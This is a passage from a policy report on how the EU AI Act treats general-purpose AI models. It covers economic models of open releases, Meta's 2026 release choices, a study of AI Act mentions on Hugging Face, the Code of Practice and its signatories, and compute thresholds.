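A modest penalty is enough to get the weak model opened at either threshold, but the outcome for the strong model depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, the maker would lose money by opening the strong model, however the players divided the revenue, so it would keep the model closed and pay the penalty. If the penalty rose above 0.92, the maker would leave the market. At a threshold of 0.2, the regulator could get the strong model opened, but only with a penalty ten times as large as the one needed for the weak model at 0.6.

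For strong models, an openness rule can at best move money from the maker to the specialist, while for weak models it can benefit both. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust the penalty to the model's performance and avoid thresholds that makers of strong models will ignore.

This result depends heavily on the assumed cost of release, ax, which rises with performance. At a threshold of 0.6, release alone costs 0.6 for the strong model, about half of revenue. Qiu and colleagues justify the term partly by the cost of managing safety risks, but uploading weights costs very little. Without this term, a penalty of about 0.42 would be enough to get the developer to open the strong model.

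They also compare the game with actual releases and report that better models tend to have more closed components. One exception in their data is DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024 that scored 87.2% on the knowledge test MMLU, while the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.3%. Performance therefore isn't the only thing that decides whether a company opens its model.

### Openness, prices and subsidies in two later models

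Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a paper they revised in November 2026, hold performance constant and look at customer loyalty. A developer sells access to a company that builds an application. In the second period a rival developer appears, and the application company can switch. Using the first model has taught it how to adapt that model, which is a reason to stay. But whatever the first developer published also makes the rival's model easier to adapt. The company stays if:

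kQ ≥ x

Q is the effort it put into adaptation in the first period, k is how much it learned from each unit of use, and x is again openness.

If learning is weak, the developer opens the model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If learning is stronger, the developer still charges a high fee but restricts openness to keep the customer. If learning is very strong, it lowers the fee and opens the model up again, because heavy use now makes the customer loyal later.

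If a law required full openness, this last strategy would fail. The customer would leave anyway, so the developer would have no reason to keep the fee low. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if the harm from the higher fee exceeds the benefit of easier adaptation. With their illustrative values and k = 0.26, the first-period fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and adaptation effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period effort rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1, but total welfare still falls by about 3%. With the other values unchanged, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range the paper considers.

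Both papers conclude that too strict an openness rule can backfire, but they disagree about how. In the game by Qiu and colleagues, the maker may refuse to open its model or may withdraw, but if it complies, the specialist improves the model more. In the game by Xu and colleagues, the developer complies and raises its price, so the customer may improve the model less. This second danger is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download and run for free. It matters more for a developer such as Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its cloud.

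Xu and colleagues also consider a merger between the developer and its customer. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which now trains a model with SpaceXAI, is similar. A merger removes the fee between the two companies and encourages adaptation, but it ties the customer to one developer's model. In their analysis, welfare rises if learning is strong but can fall if learning is weak, because the merged company gives up a rival model that would have been cheaper to adapt.

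Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, do not include the choice of openness. In their analysis, a provider keeps its model on its own computers, and two competing firms pay to fine-tune and use it. Policies that strengthen competition on quality always help consumers, but those that strengthen price competition help only when computing or data preparation is expensive. When these are cheap, lower prices weaken the firms' incentive to fine-tune, and consumers lose more from the drop in quality than they save.

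The two later papers seem to conflict on subsidies. Qian and colleagues find that a computing subsidy always benefits consumers, although the benefit exceeds the public cost only when computing and data preparation are cheap. (One paragraph of their policy advice reverses this, apparently by mistake.) Xu and colleagues find that a subsidy can leave consumers worse off. The difference comes mostly from who receives the money. Qian and colleagues subsidise the provider's costs, so the provider lowers its price for fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues subsidise the customer's use of the model, and the developer may respond by raising its fee by more than the subsidy and restricting openness. Xu and colleagues also allow the developer only two possible fees, which probably makes its reaction more abrupt than it would be in practice.

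### What the exemption is worth

The game by Qiu and colleagues is the closest of the three to the AI Act, which does not force anyone to open a model. The exemption is all-or-nothing in both. But the legal test does not measure openness on a single scale, because a model with a restrictive licence fails however much its developer publishes.

The penalty in the game corresponds to the cost of the duties that an exempt provider avoids, mainly writing technical documentation and appointing an EU representative. A non-exempt provider that ignored these duties would risk a fine, but it can avoid the fine by complying, so the exemption is worth at most the cost of complying.

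That is unlikely to be enough for a successful company. In the weak-model example, the penalty had to be about a third of the revenue from the closed model. If the paperwork cost €300,000, the exemption would change the decision only for a closed model that earned less than about €870,000. If the European Commission relaxed its test so that the threshold fell from 0.6 to 0.2, that limit would rise to about €1.5 million. These sums depend on one set of invented values, but they show the rough proportions. Meta's reported AI investment of $60 billion to $65 billion, cited by Foster, is tens of thousands of times larger than any plausible saving on documents.

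Small developers with a little revenue to lose are the most likely to respond to the exemption, though those among them who care most about reputation would probably publish their models even without it.

In the game, the most capable models need the largest penalty, but the Act provides no penalty for systemic-risk models because the exemption does not cover them. This isn't necessarily a mistake by lawmakers, since Qiu and colleagues treat openness as beneficial and acknowledge that they leave out safety risks.

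### Commercial reasons for openness

Foster's study of AI value chains explains openness as a business strategy, which he calls "strategic market openness". He bases the argument on earlier research and companies' own statements, and he identifies several motives:

- A free model can attract customers to a paid one. Google and xAI have published smaller or older models and kept their best ones closed.
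- A widely used model can become an industry standard. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that Meta can add innovations to its products more easily if other companies build on its technology.
- Open tools can sell infrastructure. Google designed its free TensorFlow software to work well with the specialised chips in its cloud.
- Open models increase competition and push down prices, which can hurt rivals that depend on selling access.
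- Some developers have political or scientific aims. Chinese companies may use open models to stay competitive under trade restrictions, and the academic project behind the BLOOM model wanted to share knowledge.

*Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* adds that a developer can improve the next version of its model by learning from how others customise the current one. Xu and colleagues cite a July 2026 letter in which AI developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier.

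Foster does not list relief from regulation among the motives he describes. He was not testing for it, so its absence is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter. But any of the commercial motives could easily be worth more to a large company than an exemption from preparing a set of documents.

### Meta's changes of course in 2026

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but on 8 April 2026 it released the first Muse Spark only through its own applications and an API. It moved back towards openness on 10 August, when it released the small open model Muse Glimmer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's case for open source. In early September, according to Constantin, Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

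On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion total parameters. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta considered the release safe because it had given the model extra safety training and the model met the thresholds of Meta's internal risk framework. The Chinese outlet 界面新闻 (2026) reported in *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* that Meta called Muse Spark Open weaker than a model it had unveiled earlier that week, and that Meta was keeping its most advanced technology closed. This fits both Foster's account and the game, in which makers of strong models prefer to keep them closed.

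Competition is another possible explanation. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones, excluding Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American company Reflection. A company that wanted developers to build on its technology had good reason to respond.

The exemption cannot explain why Meta closed its main model in April and opened one in October, because its terms were the same in both months. However, enforcement began in August, eight days before Meta released Muse Glimmer under a standard open-source licence, so the exemption could have played some part in that release. The exemption is a poor explanation for Muse Spark Open, which Meta released with commercial restrictions that probably disqualify it. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the exemption was never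 available. If it is below that class, Meta could have gained the exemption by dropping the restrictions, but evidently valued them more.

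## What publishers on Hugging Face say about the AI Act

Meta has explained its release decisions in public, but most people who publish models never do. The best evidence of how they respond to the AI Act is what they write beside their files on Hugging Face. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, University of Passau, November 2026) reports a search of the whole site for references to the Act.

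### The search

The researchers collected the public repositories that users had created by 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. A repository holds a model, a dataset or a Space, which is an application that runs on Hugging Face's site. They took each repository's card (the page that describes it), the discussions in which users comment on it, and the titles and messages of its commits (the recorded changes to its files). This gave them about 4.2 million cards, just over one million discussions and, by their count, 73 million commits.

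The researchers searched for "AI Act", "AIA", "Artificial Intelligence Act" and the Act's number, 2024/1689, and found 3,332 matches. Two of the researchers independently sorted every match by hand and agreed on 96%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people always agree, was 0.93 overall and 0.79 for the discussions. More than half the matches were irrelevant or not in English. Most of the false matches came from "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

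| Kind of mention | Cards | Discussions | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about compliance or responsibility | 1,129 | 16 | 63 |
| Material that explains the Act or uses its text | 137 | 7 | 34 |
| Tool for checking or supporting compliance | 116 | 3 | 35 |
| Claim that the Act does not apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Alleged violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

The 1,394 cards are 0.033% of the total, or about one in 3,000. Among model cards alone, the rate is about one in 2,000. Some of the study's counts differ by one or two between passages.

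### Who is responsible, according to the cards

On model cards, 955 of the 1,012 mentions of the AI Act (94%) are statements about compliance or who is responsible for it, usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Some publishers declare that their model or licence complies, and others classify their product, for example as possibly high-risk. Others pass responsibility to users or to the developers of the model they started from. One has EU users "acknowledge" that the Act applies to their use. The researchers give examples of each type but did not count each one, so it is unclear how many publishers pass responsibility on.

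A publisher may be right that users have duties, but saying so does not remove its own. If the publisher is the provider of a general-purpose model, Article 53 applies unless the publisher clearly excludes the EU market. The Commission's guidelines give more support to publishers that point to the original developer, because someone who lightly fine-tunes another company's model usually takes on none of the provider's duties.

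Mojica-Hanke and colleagues criticise the statements for covering who is responsible but not how anyone complies, which leaves readers unable to check them. They recommend that publishers at least point to the part of their documentation that supports each claim.

Of the 171 Space cards that mention the Act, 75 belong to compliance tools, such as programs that classify a product's risk or audit other people's model cards.

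### Mistakes about scope

One of the nine publishers who claimed that the Act did not apply argued that its model was not general-purpose because the Act sets a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. That figure is an indication in the European Commission's guidelines, not a threshold in the Act. But the mistake is easy to make, because the Commission writes in its summary that a model "is considered to be" general-purpose if it exceeds that figure and generates certain types of output.

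The publisher may still have reached the right conclusion, since smaller models usually fall outside Chapter V. Assuming that nothing else in the Act applies would be a more serious mistake. For example, a small image generator can be part of a system that has to label its output.

Another publisher marked its repository "uncertified", saying that no authority yet existed to confirm that it complied with the Act. Chapter V does not require model providers to obtain a certificate, so the lack of a certifying authority does not exempt them from its obligations.

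### Complaints and a withdrawn model

One user opened ten of the 15 discussions that alleged violations. Repository owners hid two of the ten, and other commenters reported the user as spam in three. At least one of the user's complaints relied on Article 10, which governs data for high-risk systems and does not apply until December 2027. Of the other five discussions, four were about licences or copyright and one was about a model's ethics. Five complaints among a million discussions are too few for the AI Office to rely on Hugging Face's users to find violations.

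The clearest example of a company changing what it offered is Stability AI's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators it released in 2022. The company said in a discussion that it had withdrawn them partly to tidy up its range of models and partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026.

It is unclear which requirements the publisher meant. The date fits Article 50 better than Chapter V, whose deadline for models this old is August 2027. Article 50 requires systems that generate images to mark them in machine-readable form. That rule took effect in August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on the market.

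Withdrawal is one possible outcome in the game by Qiu and colleagues, but Stability AI's decision is weak evidence for it. A company loses little by withdrawing old models that newer ones have replaced, and Stability AI also gave another reason.

### Why publishers may think they are exempt

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers say nothing about the Act because they rely on the open-source exemption. Uploading a model to Hugging Face is not enough to qualify, and the researchers cite several studies that suggest many repositories would fail the conditions on licences and published information, although these date from before the duties applied:

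- Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards in a 2024 study and found that fewer than half of models had a card. This figure is out of date. By September 2026, 66.4% of model repositories had one, though the Passau researchers counted any card, even an empty one.
- Longpre and colleagues, also in 2024, found no licence for more than 70% of the datasets they audited on Hugging Face and GitHub, the main site for sharing software code.
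- Stalnaker and colleagues, in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2026, found a machine-readable licence for only 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets on Hugging Face.

Even a declared licence may be incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, 2026) audited 6,664 models and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text their permissive labels required. An "MIT" label probably shows what the publisher intended, but anyone relying on the licence needs its terms and a copyright notice, and only 3.2% of the models had both.

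A model's licence label may also be wrong. Oderinwale, Laufer and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied about two million models and found that licences tend to become more permissive as people modify models. For example, Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses, but people who modify Gemma models often publish the results under Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. They may think their models qualify for the open-source exemption, but they cannot grant rights that Google kept.

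These figures show that many publishers would be wrong to rely on the exemption, but not whether they do rely on it, because nobody asked them. The exemption also cannot justify disclosing nothing, because exempt providers must still publish a summary of their training data. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, the guide by Osborne and colleagues, says the provider must publish that summary wherever it distributes the model, including on open repositories.

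### What a word search misses

The 0.033% share measures mentions of the Act, not compliance with it. A publisher can comply without naming the Act, for instance by linking to a training-data summary, and one that does mention it may still be breaking it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues state both points. They also counted only mentions in English, so they would have missed a company that described its compliance only in French or German.

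Chapter V probably places no duties on the providers of most repositories. More than half of the cards belong to datasets and Spaces, and Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* explains that the Act directly regulates only general-purpose models. Many of the model repositories contain small, specialised or lightly modified models, or come from hobbyists. If only one model repository in 1,000 belonged to a provider with duties, the site would have about 3,000 such models. Compared with that number, the 1,012 model cards that mention the Act would not look so few, though they may not belong to the same models.

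The study also excludes gated repositories, where users must accept conditions before downloading. Meta distributes Llama this way, so the study leaves out some of the companies most likely to have duties. A better test would be to list models that are clearly general-purpose and look for the documents the Act requires from their providers.

### Signing the Code and publishing information

A German study comes closer to that test. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the state-owned company Bundesdruckerei published in June, compares 39 language models for use in public administration. For the part on transparency, the researchers took 20 questions from the documentation form in the Code of Practice and added another on whether the provider had signed the Code. They searched providers' websites, model cards and technical papers for answers, and gave each answer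 up to two points, for a maximum of 42.

Models from signatories of the Code averaged 27.6 points and the others 26.3, but signing the Code earned two points. Without that question, signatories' models would have averaged 25.6 out of 40 and the others 26.3, so signing was not associated with greater transparency.

| Area | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and usage policies | 63.0% | 46.8% |
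| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Dalerci and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the kinds of company in each group. The signatories in their sample were Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which sell access to models and need usage policies. The other group published more open-weight models, and it is hard to release weights without describing the architecture.

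The comparison is weak evidence of whether signing changes a company's behaviour, because many of the models, including GPT-4o, came out before the Code existed. The form also covers information that providers have to give the AI Office on request, so a signatory could complete the form and still score badly on what it publishes.

The highest score, 38, went to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the AI Act in mind by a developer outside the signatory group. In one discussion in the Passau study, a user welcomed the developers' statement that they had considered the Act's transparency obligations, and in this case published documentation supports the statement. The lowest score, 18, went to a Mistral model that another company had fine-tuned. Companies that fine-tune models usually describe their own changes but don't repeat the original developer's disclosures, and the Commission doesn't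 expect them to.

### Should Hugging Face check?

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues propose that Hugging Face check repositories automatically, much as GitHub warns developers about insecure software components. A program would determine whether a repository needs documentation under the Act, look for that documentation and notify the publisher of anything missing. Hugging Face would also supply templates, and perhaps a language model to help publishers fill them in.

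A program could check whether a repository has a licence file and a training-data summary, but not whether the summary is accurate. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar prototype, which encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of licence conflicts in software applications.

Determining who needs the documents is much harder. The answer depends on the model's training compute and range of tasks, how far the publisher modified someone else's model, and whether the upload is part of a commercial activity. Hugging Face has little of this information. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models declare even their training data in their metadata, the part of a card that software can read reliably. A program that treated 10^23 FLOP as a fixed limit would repeat one publisher's mistake across the site.

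Small error rates would also matter, because publishers would soon learn to ignore the program's warnings if most were false. If 3,000 of the three million models had providers with duties and the program wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would send about 30,000 false warnings, ten for every model it was meant to find.

Asking publishers would work better than guessing. The guide by Osborne and colleagues already comes with an app that helps developers work out whether they are providers. Hugging Face could put similar questions in its upload form for large models and add a field for training compute, which would also help anyone who later modifies a model apply the one-third rule. Letting a language model write the answers is riskier, because it lacks information about how the developer trained the model and could produce more of the unsupported statements that the study criticises.

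Hugging Face is not the provider of the models its users upload, so Chapter V does not require it to check them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that it might face legal risk when users break the rules, but they do not identify a provision that would make it liable. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to deal with illegal content they learn about, but not to monitor everything. A private reminder to the publisher would fit this role. If Hugging Face publicly labelled models as non-compliant or removed them, it would have to make legal judgments about other people's work and handle their appeals.

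Hugging Face also has more urgent things to check. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an investigation by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found evidence of moderation in 3% of the Spaces it audited. Some of the audited Spaces could produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want hosts to have due-diligence duties to prevent such images. The case for a legal duty to prevent these images is much stronger than the case for a duty to check for missing paperwork.

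Hugging Face's independence could also become a problem. Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company, and Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raised the question of whether Nvidia would steer developers towards its own products. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, but it also publishes models there and would check its competitors' documentation as well as its own. The AI Office could reduce this conflict by writing the questions and templates itself and having Hugging Face only display them.

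## The Code of Practice and the other instruments for keeping the rules current

Lawmakers required providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but did not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) explain that lawmakers faced a trade-off, because detailed rules for a fast-moving technology may be out of date before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The EU usually has standards bodies such as CEN-CENELEC work out the technical detail, but this can take years, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply one year after the AI Act entered into force. The Code of Practice was meant to provide the detail in the meantime.

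### Thirteen experts and 1,400 participants

The AI Office launched the drafting process in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and member states. They made more than 1,600 written submissions over three rounds of consultation and attended 40 workshops.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Code was legally due by 2 May 2025 but was published on 10 July, 23 days before providers' duties began. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, still had to decide whether the Code was adequate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported their approval on 1 August, the day before the duties began.

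Companies therefore had little time to adapt to the final text. The AI Office promised that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith.

### What signatories commit to

The Transparency chapter contains three measures and a form for documenting a model. The Copyright chapter contains five measures, which cover a provider's copyright policy, how it collects material from websites, and the risk that its model infringes copyright. A provider that follows this chapter can show that it meets the AI Act's copyright duty, but it could still lose a copyright case, because the courts decide what EU copyright law requires.

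The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. As Soder and Prović describe it, a provider first writes a framework that defines how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model at set points during development, for example by red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It compares the results with its limits and decides whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop. It must also protect unreleased weights from theft, send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release and, in some circumstances, bring in outside evaluators.

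Some of the commitments concern the company more than the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

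Earlier drafts of the Code also had provisions on whistleblowers. The final text only refers to the existing EU directive, which Soder and Prović think would probably not protect employees in the United States. Those employees include many of the people who could tell the AI Office about an undisclosed base model or a skipped test.

### Who has signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories and, separately, xAI.

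| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list, among others | Alibaba, Cursor, DeepSeek, Moonshot |

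The list of signatories has shrunk by at least four names in 13 months. For example, the European Commission included Accexible on an earlier version but not on this one, and does not explain why on the page. The largest signatories have stayed. Companies can join at any time, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those without systemic-risk models can choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter.

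The more serious gap is in open-weight models. Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which have signed the Code, have published some, but Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are among the most important developers of such models, have not signed.

### What a signature is worth

A provider can use the Code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission focuses on checking whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter, so xAI has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

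The Code gives signatories a convenient way to show that they comply, but it does not give them a *presumption of conformity*, which means that the authorities accept that a company complies unless there is evidence that it does not. Companies get this presumption from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an early 2025 article about the code's second draft, described adherence to an approved code as giving a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council of the EU rejected that reading in recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which describes the codes as having limited legal effect.

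A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties but must explain its own methods to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its practices with the Code's measures. For instance, if Meta had no separate team for risk assurance, it could explain who does that work instead. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

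A company that rejects the Code may therefore still have to compare its practices with the Code's. Soder and Prović expected most providers to sign for this reason. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is too strong, since Meta refused and xAI signed only one chapter, but refusing does create extra work.

### Six instruments compared

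The Code is one of several instruments the EU can use to add detail to Chapter V or change it without passing a new law.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Legal force | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office | Voluntary; one way to show compliance | First version took about a year; review at least every two years |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Not binding; explain how it will enforce the Act | First version took about three months from the start of consultation |
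| Delegated acts on thresholds | The Commission; Parliament or Council can object | Binding | Drafting time, then normally three months, or six if extended |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; presumption of conformity | Often years |
| Common specifications | The Commission, through an implementing act | Voluntary in principle; presumption of conformity | Available only if standards are late or unsatisfactory |
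| Other implementing acts | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Binding | Probably months |

In September 2026 the Commission's page still presented the July 2025 version of the Code of Practice. The AI Office must review the Code by about mid-2027 and may propose a quicker procedure for updates. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that put codes of practice among the year's lower priorities, so a formal revision does not seem to have been urgent.

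Interpretation can change how the Code works without a redraft. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 goes into more detail. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. Interpreting the Code is quicker than holding another three rounds of consultation, but far fewer people have a say.

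The Commission opened its consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025 and issued them 87 days later. It can amend or withdraw them whenever experience, technology or a court ruling requires. The 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models and the one-third rule for modifiers both come from the guidelines, so the Commission could change either without a vote in Parliament. It cannot change the Act this way, and the Court of Justice could reject its interpretation of the Act.

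The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic-risk models at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can also add benchmarks and indicators. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If the Commission adopted a delegated act in mid-December 2026, the act would normally take effect in mid-March 2027, or in mid-June after an extension. It could take effect sooner if both institutions said early that they would not object.

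The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has the original threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. The internal note from February had listed a review of the threshold as a priority.

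Soder and Prović had noticed the problem in July 2025. The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers in the systemic-risk class at any time, while about 33 models already exceeded the threshold. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a provider can have several models. If each had three, there would be 11 providers, which is within the range the drafters expected. But the number of models has kept growing, and each one needs its own assessment.

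Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude many of them. Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. The model Cursor is now training from scratch, estimated at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would remain above the threshold.

**Standards and common specifications.** The Code is officially temporary, since harmonised standards are supposed to replace it. That could take a long time. Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, partly because the standards for them were not ready. The new request for standards in the Omnibus also concerns high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. Common specifications are a fallback for when standards requested by the Commission are late or poor, so they are not a quicker way to replace the Code.

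**Other implementing acts** for general-purpose models mainly govern procedure, such as how the Commission evaluates a model or imposes a fine. They can't change the 10^25 threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* discusses a draft act on enforcement that deals with AI systems.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. Its only amendment to Chapter V, in Article 56(6), limits what the Commission can do with the Code.

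Previously, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the Union, a phrase lawmakers never defined. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compared it to a mechanism in German labour law that lets the state extend a collective agreement to employers that did not sign it. On that reading, the Commission could have made the Code binding on companies that did not sign it, such as Meta. Parliament and the Council removed the power, reasoning that a code with limited legal effect did not need formal approval.

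Under Article 56(9), the Commission can still write common rules for all providers, but only if a code is unfinished or inadequate. It would have to find its own Code inadequate before it could use this power against companies that refused to sign.

The amendment also changes who assesses the Code. The AI Office and the AI Board used to do this together. Now the Commission does it, and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. This may speed up approval of a revised Code but give the member states less influence.

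Outside Chapter V, the Omnibus now also lets model providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. They may do this only if no other data would work, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) dismisses the Omnibus changes as "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mostly gained time. She writes chiefly about overregulation of high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models are indeed unchanged, but the end of general validity is a real concession to companies that stayed out of the Code, whether or not lawmakers intended it.

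### The dispute over the Code

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Soder and Prović defend the process in more detail, arguing that standards bodies usually allow limited public input and charge fees that can keep out smaller organisations, while independent experts considered submissions from a much wider group when drafting the Code.

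Soder and Prović also cite surveys in which 82% of US voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves and 63% doubted that government regulators understood new technologies well enough. These results support involving outsiders, but they don't show that this process gave outsiders real influence. Soder and Prović warn that consultation can become a performance.

The democratic objection is that 13 unelected people made choices that should be left to politicians. They had to decide when a company needs an outside evaluator, how much protection to give whistleblowers and which systemic risks every provider must consider. Parliament can block a delegated act that changes even one number in Article 51, but it had no vote on the Code. The member states at least assessed the Code through the AI Board.

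*The AI Act's GPAI Code* argues that the hidden policy choices fall mainly to the AI Office and the Commission, which decide whether a code is adequate and whether standards should replace it. The article proposed separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk, so that a dispute over one would not delay the others. The final Code is a single document with three separately written chapters, and xAI's partial signature shows that a company can sign some chapters without the others. The Commission could likewise revise the safety chapter without reopening the argument about copyright.

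Industry complains that the Code goes beyond the Act, and the Commission replies that a voluntary code cannot create obligations. Both have a point in the case of Commitment 8, which calls for a healthy risk culture and four separate responsibilities. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks but mentions neither. A company can therefore comply with the Act without them, but under the Commission's guidelines it should expect to explain why its own arrangements are good enough.

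The drafters did not adopt everything that civil society groups wanted, which weakens the charge of overreach. Those groups had pushed for mandatory external assessments, but the final Code requires outside evaluators only in certain circumstances. The drafters also dropped the whistleblower provisions. These changes and the loss of general validity make the Code less of a threat to companies that have not signed it, although the gap analysis still gives it influence over them.

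### Capability that comes from run-time compute

The 10^25 threshold rests on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mostly on its training. But a model can also do better when it uses more computation to answer a question, for example by reasoning at length before replying or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Software can also let it work on a task for hours, using tools and checking its own results. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main compute thresholds, including the EU's, and finds that none covers this run-time compute. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen but considers them insufficient on their own.

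Kimi K2.5 shows how large the omission can be. At about two operations per token for each of its 32 billion active parameters, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes:

2 × (32 × 10^9) × 1,000 ≈ 6.4 × 10^13 FLOP

If a user has the model make 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the same question takes 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute stays at about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and its legal class does not change. Under the Commission's guidelines, run-time compute counts only when it contributes to training, as when a model generates synthetic data.

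Adding run-time compute to the threshold would be difficult because users decide how long a model works on each task, whereas training compute is a single total that the provider can calculate. Two customers could use the same model with compute budgets that differ by a factor of 10,000, and the provider of an open-weight model would not know either budget. Lowering the 10^25 threshold would be easier but crude, since it would add many weak models to a class that is already growing quickly.

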